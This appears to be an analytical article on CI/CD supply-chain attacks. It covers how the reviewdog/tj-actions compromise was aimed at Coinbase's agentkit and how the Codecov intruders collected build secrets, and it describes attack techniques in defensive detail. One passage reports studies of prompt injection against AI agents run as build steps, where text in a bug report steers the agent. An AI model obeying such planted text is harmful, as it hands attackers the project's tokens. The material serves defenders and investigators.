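# How attackers single out high-value victims after breaching shared build tools

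## What a shared build tool exposes, and what it means to single out a victim

Continuous integration and delivery (CI/CD) means using automated systems to build, test and release software whenever its code changes. Companies that do this usually use a supplier's build service, often GitHub, which also stores their code. For many of the steps, they use small tools that outsiders wrote and thousands of other companies share. An attacker who alters one of these tools can run code inside the builds of everyone who depends on it. A compromise of a shared tool that exposes many organisations at once is called a mass breach. Some attackers then take whatever they can reach. In several breaches since 2021, though, the attackers pursued only a few of the exposed organisations, and in one case they appear to have chosen a victim before the wider attack began.

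### One build job, from code change to release

*Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Fares, Gamage and Baudry, 2026) uses as its example a small job from Excalidraw, an open-source drawing program. The job has most of the basic parts of an automated build. It starts when a contributor proposes a change to the code, which GitHub calls a pull request. That event triggers a workflow, a file in the code repository that sets which build steps run, when, and with what permissions. GitHub passes the job to a runner, the machine that carries it out. Each of the job's two steps calls a GitHub action, a reusable build step that a project can call from its own workflow. One action comes from GitHub and copies Excalidraw's code onto the runner. The other comes from an outside developer's account and measures how big the finished program has become. The workflow gives that developer's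 action a token for the Excalidraw repository.

In a job that releases software, the runner fetches the code, outside actions and other dependencies, runs the steps, and then publishes a finished package to a registry such as npm or PyPI, from which other people's programs install it. To publish, the runner needs CI secrets, which are passwords, tokens or keys that let a build job reach other systems. GitGuardian, a company that searches code for leaked credentials, examined what one attack in March 2025 had exposed and found keys for Amazon's cloud, logins for the software registry DockerHub, tokens for the project tracker Jira and credentials for cloud.gov, a US government hosting service.

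The steps of a job share one machine, so any outside code in the job can read whatever the job can read. GitHub's security guidance warns that a single compromised action would have access to all the secrets configured on the repository, and might be able to write to the repository as well. The March 2025 attack used tj-actions/changed-files, a popular action that lists which files a change has touched. The attackers' version ran even though users had not edited their own workflows. It searched the runner's memory for credentials and printed them in the build log.

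GitHub's "all the secrets" describes the bad case, and the actual damage depends on which secrets the job held at the time. GitGuardian found 15 affected runs with no secrets in them. But GitHub's defaults were permissive. In its March 2026 security roadmap, GitHub (2026) acknowledged that it scoped secrets to a whole repository or organisation, that credentials flowed broadly into reusable workflows, and that its hosted runners could send data anywhere on the internet. An action that lists files could therefore run in a job that held the key for publishing the company's software, on a runner with unrestricted outbound internet access.

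Exposure also depends on the type of runner. GitHub's hosted runners are fresh virtual machines that are deleted after one job, along with any malicious code on them. If a company supplies its own machines instead, an intruder may persist from one job to the next and read each job's secrets.

Attackers can also get in without altering a shared action. Some workflows use a trigger called pull_request_target, which, according to GitHub, gives the job the repository's token and secrets even when a stranger proposed the change. GitHub set December 2, 2026 as the date for blocking that trigger by default in public repositories. Attackers can also exploit the AI agents that projects now run as build steps to sort bug reports or review code. These agents may inherit the job's tokens and credentials. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang,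 Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,392 workflows of this kind and confirmed 496 exploitable flaws, in which text from an outsider, such as the body of a bug report, could steer the agent or the scripts that act on its output.

### Movable tags and fixed hashes

A workflow names an outside action by its owner, project and version. The version is usually a tag, a movable label such as "v1" that points to one version of the code. Maintainers move the tag when they publish an update, and their users get the fix automatically. Anyone else who gains write access to the action's repository can also move the tag. GitHub looks up the tag each time a job runs, so the change reaches every user at their next build. Fares and colleagues report that in March 2026 attackers did this to an action from the security firm Xygeni, and that repositories using "v5" ran code that opened their runners to remote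 control.

Pinning prevents this particular attack. A project pins a dependency by specifying its exact commit hash, a fingerprint computed from the code itself, so altered code has a different hash. To substitute other code under the same hash, an attacker would have to construct two pieces of code that share a fingerprint. Since August 2025, administrators have been able to require full hashes across an organisation (GitHub, 2025). Before that, many projects did not pin. GitGuardian collected some 85,000 code changes, from 14,000 repositories, that mentioned tj-actions/changed-files in a workflow, and only 30% of them used a pinned commit.

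Pinning still has weaknesses, the largest of which is nesting. An action can call other actions, and a project that pins the outer one cannot control whether that action's author pins the inner ones. In *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, Gil, Hahami and colleagues traced the public projects that depend on reviewdog/action-setup, a small action involved in the March 2025 attack. They found 3,047 direct dependents and 159,986 at the outermost level they traced. GitHub plans to address nesting with a lock file that records the hash of every nested action, and to stop the job if a hash doesn't match.

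The other weakness of pinning is that a hash fixes which code runs but doesn't show who wrote it. Anyone can copy a public project, creating a fork, and add code to it. GitHub stores commits from forks and the original in one network, so a hash from a stranger's fork can be called up under the original project's name. GitHub advises users to check the source by hand. By November 2026 attackers were exploiting this gap to disguise malicious commits, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Found a Way Around GitHub SHA Pinning* (2026), and the new lock files had not solved the problem. Pinning also has a small drawback, since GitHub's automatic alerts about vulnerable actions skip any action pinned by hash.

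### How long a stolen secret stays useful

GitHub creates a separate token at the start of each job. The token works only on the repository that contains the workflow and expires when the job finishes. According to GitHub, it lasts at most six hours on GitHub's own runners. A personal access token instead lets its holder act on GitHub as a particular user, potentially in every project where that user has rights, until it expires or somebody revokes it. Gil and colleagues estimate that in the attack that reached Coinbase, one maintainer's personal access token gave access to two separate open-source projects, though only one of them had stored it.

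Someone who steals a job token must use it while the job is still running, perhaps for a few minutes, but someone who steals a personal access token, a cloud key or a registry password has time to find out whose it is before using it. This is a good part of why GitHub now urges projects to stop storing such secrets and to have each workflow prove its identity with a short-lived token instead.

Anyone can generally read a public repository's build logs. GitHub masks secrets in them, but its filter mostly searches for exact values, so a secret in another encoding can get through. The tj-actions attackers printed the secrets they stole in encoded form. StepSecurity, the firm that detected the attack, saw no evidence that the code had sent secrets to a remote server, according to ITPro's *Organizations urged to act fast after GitHub Action supply chain attack*. Since anyone could read the secrets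 in the public logs, the use of one in a later break-in would not by itself identify the tj-actions attackers as the culprits.

### Four counts that reports run together

Selective exploitation means acting against only some of the organisations that a mass breach exposes. It is hard to recognise because a short list of victims can also result from expired tokens, jobs that held nothing of value, or owners who changed their passwords in time. Distinguishing deliberate selection from these other causes requires four separate counts: the organisations that use the tool, those that ran the compromised version, those whose secrets leaked, and those where somebody used a secret.

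GitGuardian and Endor Labs both measured the tj-actions attack in some detail. GitGuardian used public build logs, and Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories* reports the figures Endor Labs published. Both firms counted repositories or runs, and one organisation can own hundreds of repositories, so their figures only approximate how many organisations were affected.

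| Count | tj-actions/changed-files, March 2025 |
|---|---|
| Use the tool | More than 23,000 repositories (Gil and colleagues); 5,416 that Endor Labs found (Daily Security Review) |
| Ran the bad version | 276 runs with signs of it, among 1,104 in the attack window (GitGuardian); at most 614 repositories (Daily Security Review) |
| Leaked secrets | 218 repositories (Daily Security Review); 603 individual secrets (GitGuardian) |
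| Had a secret used | Unknown |

The figure of 614 is an upper limit because Endor Labs counted every repository that ran the action during the period, including some that had pinned it and others that ran it before the attackers moved the tags. The 218 that leaked secrets are less than 1% of the 23,000 users, or 4% of the 5,416. Of GitGuardian's 603 secrets, 466 were job tokens that expired within hours, and when the company tested the whole set, it could confirm only 1%, or about six, as still valid. GitGuardian's numbers leave out private repositories, whose logs outsiders cannot read, so the true totals are probably higher, though nobody knows by how much.

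Public accounts often describe the first of these numbers in terms that fit the third. In *Critical GitHub Attack* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier quoted a news report about the 23,000 repositories, and a commenter, Vesselin Bontchev, replied that the key word was "potential" and that the estimate of repositories with exposed secrets was 218. Specialists make this mistake too, as when Fares and colleagues write that the attack compromised tens of thousands of workflows. That is hard to reconcile with GitGuardian's count of 1,104 runs unless "compromised" means only that a workflow referred to the action.

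The same thing happened in November 2026 with a campaign called wfx-loot. The attacker used stolen GitHub accounts to plant secret-stealing malware without going through a shared action. The security firm Aikido counted 4,837 hijacked accounts, 61,764 repositories probed, and at least 1,835 where the malware ran (Bailey, 2026, *wfx-loot*). The headline of *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) put the number of repositories hit in the tens of thousands, while the summary beneath it put the number where the malware ran at more than 1,800. The attacker also reversed each change and deleted the record of the run within about a minute, so an owner who inspects the code afterwards may find nothing wrong.

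Attackers can also use far fewer secrets than were leaked. In September 2025 a campaign called GhostAction stole an estimated 3,325 secrets from at least 817 repositories, according to Daily Security Review's *GhostAction Supply Chain Attack on GitHub Exposes 3,325 Secrets*. One was the token that the FastUUID project uses to publish its package on PyPI. The thieves could have used it to send malicious code to everyone who installs FastUUID, but no such release appeared before the maintainers cleaned up. The attackers may have had no interest in FastUUID, or they may not have got round to it. We can't tell which from the counts alone.

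The order of the attackers' steps, the accounts they tried and sometimes the code itself are better evidence that they chose a particular victim. Some attackers use a target-checking payload, which is malicious code that acts only when it runs in a chosen organisation's environment. This narrows the targets early, so thousands of organisations may run the compromised version while only one loses anything.

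### Three orders of events

Attackers can reach a small number of victims through different sequences of steps, and the sequence affects what investigators find and how long defenders have to react.

An attacker may choose the victim first and then build a route to it. They look up which outside tools the target uses in its builds, then which tools those depend on, and work back until they find a weak one. Gil and colleagues found that the March 2025 attacker wrote code that looked specifically for a Coinbase repository and ran it there before releasing the general version. A token's limited lifetime offers little protection against this approach, because the attacker is ready to act as soon as the job starts.

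Other attackers steal from everyone and sort afterwards. In 2021 intruders altered a script that customers of Codecov, a code-testing service, ran in their builds. They collected secrets from the builds that ran it, then searched those secrets for ways into particular companies. Attackers who work this way need long-lasting keys, since short-lived job tokens are nearly worthless to them. A company that replaces its keys quickly may make the stolen ones useless before the attackers get to them.

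The thief may also pass the access to others and let them choose the victims. Criminals who sell network access to ransomware gangs do this, and the buyer decides which companies look able to pay. The delay can then be even longer, and it is hard to predict who will be harmed from the motives of the person who breached the tool.

A single campaign can also combine these sequences. The attacker who targeted Coinbase got a token for the Coinbase repository, then used the same action to attack all of the action's users less than two hours later. Gil and colleagues list why the attacker did this as an open question.

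## How the reviewdog and tj-actions attack reached Coinbase

The attacker tampered with four open-source repositories before any malicious code ran at Coinbase, using the credential stolen at each step to reach the next. Most public knowledge of this route comes from Gil and colleagues at Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, who traced it backwards. In March 2025 they connected the mass breach of tj-actions/changed-files to Coinbase, and on April 2 they published the earlier steps, which began with a theft from a Java project in December 2024.

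| Date (all times UTC) | Where the attacker's code ran | Credential taken | What it opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 6, 2024, 02:39 | spotbugs/sonar-findbugs | A SpotBugs maintainer's personal access token | Membership of spotbugs/spotbugs for an account the attacker controlled |
| March 11, 2025, 10:52 | spotbugs/spotbugs | A reviewdog maintainer's personal access token | The "v1" tag of reviewdog/action-setup |
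| March 11, 2025, between 18:42 and 20:31 | tj-actions/changed-files | The personal access token of the project's bot account | The code and tags of tj-actions/changed-files |
| March 14, 2025, 15:10 | coinbase/agentkit | A job token with write permissions | The agentkit repository, until the job ended |

### From SpotBugs to reviewdog

SpotBugs is a tool that looks for bugs in Java code. On November 28, 2024, one of its maintainers put their personal access token into a workflow in a related repository, spotbugs/sonar-findbugs, to get around a problem with an automated build. The workflow used the pull_request_target trigger, which exposed the token to changes proposed by strangers. Eight days later, an account called randolzfow proposed a change to a script used in the build. The build ran the changed script, which gave the attacker the token.

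In the detailed timeline in Gil and colleagues' report, the attacker's first recorded act is the pull request of December 6, 2024. The only November event is the maintainer's edit. Several accounts nevertheless date the start of the attack to November, including the summary at the top of the same report and Infosecurity Magazine's *Tj-actions Supply Chain Attack Traced Back to Single GitHub Token Compromise*.

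The token then apparently went unused for three months. On the morning of March 11, 2025, the attacker used it to add a new account, jurkaofavak, as a member of the main SpotBugs repository. Two minutes later, the new account uploaded a branch containing its own workflow and deleted the branch within a second, but GitHub had already started running the workflow. The workflow collected all the repository's secrets, encrypted them so that only the attacker could read them, and left them for download. One of the secrets was the personal access token of a maintainer of both SpotBugs and reviewdog, a project that publishes tools for automated code review.

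Nobody could have found this weakness by inspecting reviewdog's code, because the token that could alter reviewdog sat in another project's settings.

Investigators first suspected that the attacker had got in through reviewdog's practice of automatically inviting code contributors to join the organisation and giving them write access. Adnan Khan, the independent researcher who first pointed to reviewdog, drew attention to this practice, and the project's maintainer agreed that it might have been the way in. As late as March 25, Odlund (2025), in *OWASP OSS Risk 2*, called an automated invitation the most likely explanation. But the cloud security company Wiz had already ruled it out in a March 21 update to *New GitHub Action supply chain attack* (2025), which reported that the attacker had hijacked an existing account. The invitation policy may still have increased the risk, since every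 extra person with write access has a token that can leak from somewhere else.

### Under two hours on one tag

About six hours after stealing the reviewdog token, the attacker began preparing to use it. Using an account named iLrmKCu86tjwp8, the attacker copied reviewdog/action-setup and made 13 commits in the copy, some malicious and some apparently for cleanup. The attacker made another 15 commits in a copy of a sister action, reviewdog/action-typos. At 18:42 the attacker moved the "v1" tag in the original reviewdog/action-setup to a malicious commit, and at 20:31 moved it back to clean code.

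Any project that ran "v1" in those 110 minutes would have run the attacker's code, and tj-actions/changed-files did. Its builds used another action by the same maintainers, tj-actions/eslint-changed-files, which called reviewdog/action-setup by its "v1" tag. The malicious code read the runner's memory and printed the secrets it found, encoded, to the build log. These included a personal access token for the project's bot account, which had write access to tj-actions/changed-files.

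GitHub's audit log does not record tag changes for organisations on its free plan, according to Gil and colleagues. Nobody publicly connected reviewdog to the attack until Khan did on March 16. Wiz thought the attacker might have restored the tag to hide the compromise, which would imply that they had a narrow goal and had already achieved it.

On March 19, CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, said in a public notice that the reviewdog compromise had "potentially enabled" the one at tj-actions. There is now little reason to doubt that link. Gil and colleagues recovered the commits and matched them to the tag changes in reviewdog's logs, and SecurityWeek reports that their company had confirmed its findings with the maintainers of both reviewdog and SpotBugs.

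### Code that ran only for Coinbase

On the afternoon of March 12, less than a day after the theft of the tj-actions token, an account called 2ft2dKo28UazTZ copied three Coinbase projects, onchainkit, agentkit and x402, in under four minutes. It did nothing more with onchainkit and x402, but it began editing the workflow files in its copy of agentkit, a framework that lets AI agents carry out transactions on a blockchain. An hour and a half later it copied tj-actions/changed-files and practised creating and deleting two tags there, v47 and v39, the tag agentkit's workflow used to call the action.

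A second account, mmvojwip, took over on the evening of March 13 with its own copy of agentkit. According to Wiz, a malicious commit targeting Coinbase repositories was made in tj-actions/changed-files the same day. Omer Gil of Unit 42 told The Hacker News (2025) that the commit's payload fetched the token GitHub issues for each job only if the repository belonged to Coinbase. Daily Security Review's *Coinbase Targeted in GitHub Actions Breach* reports that the payload also ran for one other owner, mmvojwip. The attacker probably added that name to test the code on their own copy of agentkit before using it on the real one.

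Published accounts differ on how the real agentkit ran this code. In their April 2 summary, Gil and colleagues write that the attacker moved a tag in tj-actions/changed-files, so agentkit's next build picked up the malicious version. The Hacker News describes a pull request from a copied repository that changed agentkit's workflow file to point at that version. Wiz found an agentkit build log tied to a commit in which the attacker impersonated a Coinbase employee, and called this a parallel attempt. The attacker may have tried both routes.

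The check for Coinbase's name makes more sense if the attacker moved a tag. Every other project on that tag would have run the same code, and without the check their builds would have leaked tokens too, making somebody much more likely to notice. If the attacker had changed only agentkit's workflow file, there would have been no other users to hide from. The practice with v39 also suggests a moved tag. Neither clue proves which method the attacker used, and the method also affects whether pinning would have protected agentkit.

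### The afternoon of March 14

At 15:10 UTC, agentkit's workflow ran the malicious version and leaked its job token. The workflow had every write permission, so anyone with the token might have been able to add code to the repository. An outside researcher warned Coinbase that its builds were running malicious code, and a maintainer deleted the workflow at 16:37.

Twenty minutes later the attacker moved all the tags of tj-actions/changed-files to a new malicious commit, disguised as the work of renovate[bot], an automated account that keeps dependencies up to date. Esler (2025), writing to a security mailing list the next day, put the change at 16:57:45 and counted 361 tagged versions.

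The new code did not check for Coinbase's name, so it went after the secrets of any build that called the action by a tag. It first downloaded a script from a public GitHub page, which the malicious version of reviewdog/action-setup had not needed to do, and this download exposed the attack. StepSecurity's monitoring product records the addresses that its users' builds normally contact. The company's account, *When 'Changed Files' Changed Everything* (Kurmi, 2025), describes how a connection new to those builds set off an alert. Many security tools would have allowed the connection because the address belonged to GitHub. StepSecurity warned other users at about 20:00, and GitHub took the action down at 14:00 the next day, about 21 hours after the attacker had moved the tags.

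Of the more than 23,000 repositories that used the action, Endor Labs found 218 that had leaked secrets. *GitHub Supply Chain Attack*, published by SignMyCode, reports that the 5,416 repositories in Endor Labs' own count belonged to 4,072 organisations. According to Kurmi, GitHub, Hugging Face, HashiCorp, Meta and Microsoft all had repositories that used the action. No public evidence suggests that the attacker wrote special code for any of these five companies.

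Coinbase's agentkit is almost certainly not among the 218 repositories Endor Labs counted as leaking secrets. According to Daily Security Review, the count began at 16:00 UTC on March 14, 50 minutes after agentkit leaked its token, and Coinbase had deleted the workflow before the mass release. Infosecurity Magazine lists Coinbase's secrets among those exposed in the 218 repositories, but this conflicts with the timeline. Anyone who studied only the mass release would therefore have missed the only victim the attacker is known to have chosen.

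### A leaked token and an "unsuccessful" attempt

Two accounts of the Coinbase attack seem to conflict. Gil and colleagues state that the attacker obtained a token with write permissions to the agentkit repository, but Wiz states that Coinbase confirmed "an unsuccessful attempt to compromise" it.

Both can be true, because a stolen token does not by itself change anything in a repository. Gil and colleagues concluded that the attacker had not managed to use Coinbase's secrets or publish packages. Coinbase told them that the attack had not damaged agentkit or any other Coinbase asset. So agentkit ran the bad version and leaked a secret, but nobody is known to have used that secret. "Unsuccessful" is a fair word for the result, but it could mislead readers into thinking that the malicious code never ran.

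The type of token stolen probably explains much of the outcome. The code aimed at Coinbase took the job token, which was useful only until the job ended. An attacker can gain time by pausing the workflow, but Raywood's *Breached GitHub Data May Only be Short-Lived Access Tokens* quotes Henrik Plate of Endor Labs as saying that nobody had observed this in the tj-actions attack.

Surprisingly, the attacker apparently had no next step ready when the token arrived, despite days of rehearsal on copies of agentkit. Perhaps they tried to use it and something in the repository's settings stopped them. Gil's hypothesis, which he told The Hacker News, includes the attacker "realizing they could not leverage their token", but he did not explain why they couldn't. The length of the job is not public either.

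The maintainer deleted the workflow 87 minutes after the leak. Unless the job was unusually long, the token had expired well before then, so Coinbase's quick response may deserve less credit for limiting the damage than Infosecurity Magazine gave it when it called the response instrumental. The deletion did prevent a second attempt, which may have mattered a lot because the attacker still controlled tj-actions/changed-files and could have tried again with better code.

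The evidence that nothing worse happened is decent but incomplete. Coinbase had an interest in playing the incident down, and its position reached the public mostly through the two security firms. A company spokesperson was not immediately available when Cybersecurity Dive asked for comment. But Gil and colleagues were able to check agentkit's public code. They had found the attacker experimenting with one of its release tags, nightly-20250311, in a copy, and they saw no sign of tampering with that tag in the original. For a while they also suspected that the attacker had used the stolen token to delete the workflow. They emailed the maintainer on the evening of March 19 and learned within 47 minutes that the maintainer had removed it after a security report.

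The attacker got code to run in the build of one open-source Coinbase project, agentkit. Nothing published suggests that they reached the exchange's internal systems or its customers' money. Gil and colleagues think agentkit was probably a means to further compromises, and Gil told The Hacker News that he strongly suspected a plan to steal cryptocurrency. Developers install agentkit to let their software handle cryptocurrency, so a malicious release might have given the attacker a way into Coinbase or a way to rob those developers and their users. In the second case, Coinbase's project would have been another shared tool used to reach other victims.

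### Was Coinbase the first target?

Hardly anyone disputes that the attacker chose Coinbase deliberately. The malicious code checked for Coinbase's name, and the copies of three Coinbase projects date from two days before the mass release. The researcher San Tran pointed out the connection on March 15. Wiz reached the same conclusion and shared its analysis privately with Coinbase, and later said that Gil and colleagues' published timeline echoed that analysis. Their agreement supports the facts, but both firms relied on much the same traces on GitHub, so it is weaker evidence of the attacker's intent than it might seem.

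It is harder to show that Coinbase was the purpose of the campaign from the beginning. Agentkit started using tj-actions/changed-files on March 7, 2025, at 20:04 UTC, three months after the attacker stole the SpotBugs token. The attacker may already have had Coinbase in mind in December, but this path into agentkit did not exist yet.

Gil and colleagues hypothesize that the attacker may have been watching which projects depended on tj-actions/changed-files and waiting for a valuable one to appear. The dates give this some support. The attacker used the SpotBugs token again less than four days after agentkit's change, following three months in which nobody has found any use of it. If the attacker had instead captured tj-actions/changed-files for general use and only then looked for a victim among thousands of projects, it would be quite a coincidence for them to choose one that had started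 depending on it that same week.

Coincidence is still possible, however. The first visible sign of the attacker's interest in Coinbase came on March 12, when they already held the tj-actions token. We would expect that order if they broke in first and chose a target afterwards. A thief interested in cryptocurrency would probably have picked Coinbase from a list of the action's users, however recently it had started using the action.

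The waiting hypothesis also assumes that the attacker knew how to get from SpotBugs to tj-actions. They would have needed to know before March 11 that SpotBugs stored a token belonging to someone with rights over reviewdog, or to work it out in the six hours between stealing that token and copying reviewdog's code. Both are possible for an attacker who understood GitHub this well.

The second token was probably stolen on March 11, 2025. Gil and colleagues give times to the second for that day's theft, and the SpotBugs maintainer verified the invitation that started it. *And I Would've Gotten Away With It, Too* (McCarthy, 2025), a later talk by a researcher at Wiz, dates the theft to December 2024. If that were right, the attacker would have had access to reviewdog all winter and waited for a reason to use it, which would make prior knowledge much easier to believe.

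Agentkit's adoption of the action seems more likely than not to have set off the events of March. There is no evidence that the December theft was aimed at Coinbase.

Coinbase may not have been the only organisation the attacker singled out. Gil and colleagues say they don't know whether the attacker went after others in the same way. In the first account's copy of agentkit, they found references to four other commits in tj-actions/changed-files, all of which had disappeared by the time they looked. Those commits may have been earlier drafts of the Coinbase code, or something else. Code written for another company could have disappeared too, and if that company's workflow never ran it, there might be no log to find. The evidence therefore only supports calling Coinbase the first known target. McCarthy likewise says only that the attacker used the tj-actions token first against Coinbase and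 then to poison the action for everybody.

### Why the attacker stopped hiding

For three days the attacker worked hard to avoid detection. They restored reviewdog's tag in less than two hours, used disposable accounts and wrote code that activated only for Coinbase and themselves. Then they changed all 361 tags of a popular action at once, and StepSecurity noticed within hours.

Gil's explanation, given to The Hacker News, is that the attacker saw Coinbase respond and feared losing access to tj-actions/changed-files. Agentkit is a public repository, so anyone watching it could have seen the workflow disappear. If the attacker expected to be discovered anyway, they had little to lose by being noticed, and a token that could reach thousands of projects might stop working by the next morning. The 20-minute interval fits this explanation well, and so do the attacker's preparations. They had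 already rehearsed moving tags and had code from the reviewdog stage that could read secrets from a runner's memory.

Cybersecurity Dive gives a different order of events, in which the attacker spent several days on the larger attack after failing at Coinbase. That can't be right if the times above are correct, but it does raise the question of whether the mass release was already planned. The known preparations suggest it wasn't, since the attacker practised on two tags, one of which agentkit used, and spent most of the time editing copies of agentkit. In the same article, Gil also says the decision to attack everyone came after Coinbase's response.

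Haste does not easily explain how the attacker collected the secrets. They printed them in public logs, where anybody could read them, and would have had to search the logs of hundreds of projects before the owners reacted. Most of what leaked was short-lived job tokens. GitGuardian argued that this was such a poor way to harvest credentials in bulk that the attacker may have been after one specific repository. The argument is reasonable, but that repository can't have been agentkit, which had dropped the action 20 minutes earlier. If GitGuardian is right, the attacker chose a second victim, whom nobody has identified.

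The attacker may simply have reused a method that had worked before. The reviewdog attack had also printed secrets to logs, which was how the tj-actions token leaked. An attacker in a hurry might have repeated this without considering how it would scale. But on March 11 the same attacker had encrypted the secrets stolen in the SpotBugs attack so that nobody else could use them. Gil and colleagues still list the choice to print to logs as a mystery, which seems right.

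Outsiders can't read the logs of private repositories, so unless the attacker had another way into those repositories, they could benefit from the mass release only through public projects. This fits Endor Labs' first interpretation of the attack, from before anyone there had heard about Coinbase. *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files supply chain attack* (Stiliadis, 2025) suggested that the attacker wanted to use open-source projects' publishing credentials to tamper with their packages. The firm had no evidence that this had happened to any package. The attacker may have had the same plan for these projects as for agentkit, with much less preparation.

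The mass release might also have been a diversion, meant to hide the attempt on Coinbase among hundreds of other leaks. There is no direct evidence for this. If it was a diversion, it worked for about a day.

Of these accounts, Gil's explains the timing most convincingly, but it relies on a single short interval and a guess about what the attacker was watching. It also does little to explain why such a careful attacker would leave the stolen secrets where anyone could take them.

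### Who was behind it

Wiz is the only investigating firm that has published a profile of the attacker. It concluded from GitHub accounts it linked to the attack that the person was active in the cryptocurrency world, spoke French and English, and worked hours consistent with Europe or Africa. Wiz did not name the accounts, so outsiders can't check the link.

The interest in cryptocurrency fits the choice of Coinbase and Gil's suspicion that the motive was money. The working hours are weaker evidence. In the timeline Gil and colleagues published, most of the attacker's recorded actions in March fall between 10:50 and 21:05 UTC, or late morning to about ten at night in Paris. Two others, one in December and one in March, fall after three in the morning Paris time. All of these times would also fit someone in New York who got up early and stopped at about ten at night. Wiz presumably had many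 more timestamps, and the languages are also some evidence, but neither would be hard to fake.

GitHub no longer shows any of the five disposable accounts the attacker used in this chain. Gil and colleagues suspect that, once the work was done, the attacker deliberately broke GitHub's rules to get at least three of them hidden. GitHub would neither confirm nor deny this to The Hacker News. The researchers could still recover many of the commits through GitHub's shared storage for forks, which the attacker had exploited to plant them.

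No public attribution or arrest appears to have followed the attack. McCarthy's account of the investigation, given six months later, does not name a suspect. In August 2026 Australian police arrested two suspected members of TeamPCP, a group blamed for a long series of attacks through open-source software, but nothing published so far connects the group to the Coinbase attack. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports that TeamPCP emerged only in late 2025, more than half a year after that attack.

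## How the Codecov attackers sorted what they had stolen

In the Coinbase attack, the malicious code itself selected the victim. Four years earlier, the people who broke into Codecov gave every customer the same code, and if they singled out any victims, they did so later, from the secrets they had collected. Codecov makes tools that measure code coverage, the share of a program's code that its automated tests run. Between January 31 and April 1, 2021, the intruders used one of those tools to copy CI secrets from customers' builds.

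### A storage key in a public download

Codecov publishes a Docker image, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run, for customers who run Codecov on their own machines. Developers build an image in layers, each recording the changes from one step. If one step adds a file containing a password and a later step deletes it, the running program can no longer access the file, but anyone who downloads the image can still find it in the earlier layer. According to Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021), the intruder found a storage key in one of the image's intermediate layers.

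The key belonged to a Google Cloud Storage account where Codecov kept its Bash Uploader, a script that customers' builds run to send in their test results. The key let the intruder overwrite the script. Builds commonly downloaded and ran a fresh copy, so they picked up the change automatically, as builds do when an attacker moves a tag. Codecov's ready-made steps for builds on GitHub, CircleCI and Bitrise used the same script. Customers who ran Codecov on their own machines were mostly safe, even though the key had leaked from the image made for them, because their builds normally fetched the script from their own installation.

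### The same line for everyone

The intruder added one line to the script. According to Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021), the line collected the code repository's address and all of the job's environment variables, then sent them to a server outside Codecov. Environment variables are named values that a runner makes available to a job's programs, and companies often use them to pass CI secrets to a build. If the transmission failed, the script kept running and the build looked normal.

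That line did not check whose build it was running in, so it would have taken whatever a job held, whether the job belonged to a bank or a hobby project. Codecov was confident that the intruder had never made any other change to the script, which would rule out a special version aimed at one company.

Timing spared some customers. Codecov counted 108 separate windows in which the script was malicious. They were spread over two months, so they averaged at most about 13 hours each, and one build could have run the malicious script while another in the same week ran a clean one. Codecov did not explain the interruptions. The intruder may have removed the line at times to make it harder to find, or Codecov's own updates may have kept overwriting it.

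The server that received the secrets also changed. Rapid7, a security company that was itself a victim, used internet-wide scans to reconstruct the server's history in *Securing the Supply Chain*. The first server was ready around February 1 and redirected web visitors to Codecov's site, so a suspicious engineer who looked up the address would probably have thought it belonged to Codecov. By February 22 the redirect was gone, and Rapid7 presumed that the machine's owner had noticed the tampering. A second server, set up to look more like Codecov's own, appeared around March 7. If the owner of the first had also removed the software that collected the secrets, the theft may have stopped for two weeks or more, though Codecov reported no pause.

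### Why a repository address helps a thief

A stolen access token is usually a long string of random-looking characters. To find out whose it is, the thief may have to present it to the service that issued it, which can leave a record. The Codecov intruders could more easily infer a secret's owner from the repository address, which normally contains the name of the hosting service, the account that owns the code and the project. They could also guess what the secret gave access to from the name of its environment variable, because developers tend to choose descriptive names, such as the name of the cloud provider whose key the variable holds.

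With those two labels, the intruders could search thousands of records for a company's name, or for every GitHub token, without accessing any victim's systems. They did not need to know in advance who used Codecov. They could also wait until a valuable target's name appeared in the collection.

The attackers may have copied the repository addresses for reasons other than sorting. Build systems sometimes include a login token in the address, which would make the address itself worth stealing. An automated program would also need the address to determine where to try a token. Whatever their intention, the attackers ended up with data that was easy to sort. It was also much more private than the secrets stolen in the tj-actions attack, which sat in public logs.

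### A customer compares two checksums

On the morning of April 1, a customer whom Codecov has not named downloaded the Bash Uploader and computed its checksum, a fingerprint of the file. It did not match the checksum Codecov had published on GitHub, so the customer emailed the company. The mismatch appeared because the stolen key let the intruder replace the script in Codecov's Google storage but gave no control over the company's GitHub account, where the checksum was published.

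Anyone could have made this comparison during the previous two months. Codecov acknowledged that it had not properly documented how to do it, which may partly explain why the first report took so long.

Codecov restored the script that day and revoked the key. It told its customers two weeks later, on April 15, saying it had needed time to investigate and give them accurate information. It still could not tell most of them what they had lost, so it advised them to replace every secret the script could have read. On April 29 it began showing affected customers the names of variables that had probably leaked. CISA's *Codecov releases new detections supply chain compromise* (2021) warned that this list was not exhaustive.

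### What investigators told Reuters

Within five days of the announcement, Reuters had spoken to investigators. Its report, *Codecov hackers breached hundreds of restricted customer sites*, said that the intruders had gained "restricted access to hundreds of networks" belonging to Codecov's customers. *Hundreds of networks reportedly hacked in Codecov supply chain attack*, one of the fullest retellings of that report, adds that the intruders used automation to try the stolen credentials. It also says they "put extra effort" into getting inside makers of software development programs and companies that provide technology services to many customers, such as IBM. An investigator thought the intruders could have gone on to obtain credentials for thousands of other restricted systems, which would explain why they might favour such companies.

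All of these claims rest on unnamed sources, and no agency has published the evidence behind them. The retellings also differ on who the sources were. Cybersecurity Help's *Reuters* (2021) describes them only as familiar with the investigation. Sharma's *Codecov hackers infiltrate hundreds of customer networks* places them in the FBI's San Francisco office, but an FBI spokesperson would neither confirm nor deny to Cybersecurity Dive that there was an investigation. The many articles that repeat the claims all go back to the same Reuters report, so the repetition does not make the claims more credible.

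The phrase about extra effort may be a reporter's summary rather than an investigator's own words. Some retellings quote the whole sentence as the investigator's, but Sharma puts only "makers of software development programs" in quotation marks. Extra effort also doesn't mean the attackers succeeded. IBM said it had found no modifications to code involving itself or its clients, though, as Sharma pointed out, it did not say whether anyone had stolen its credentials.

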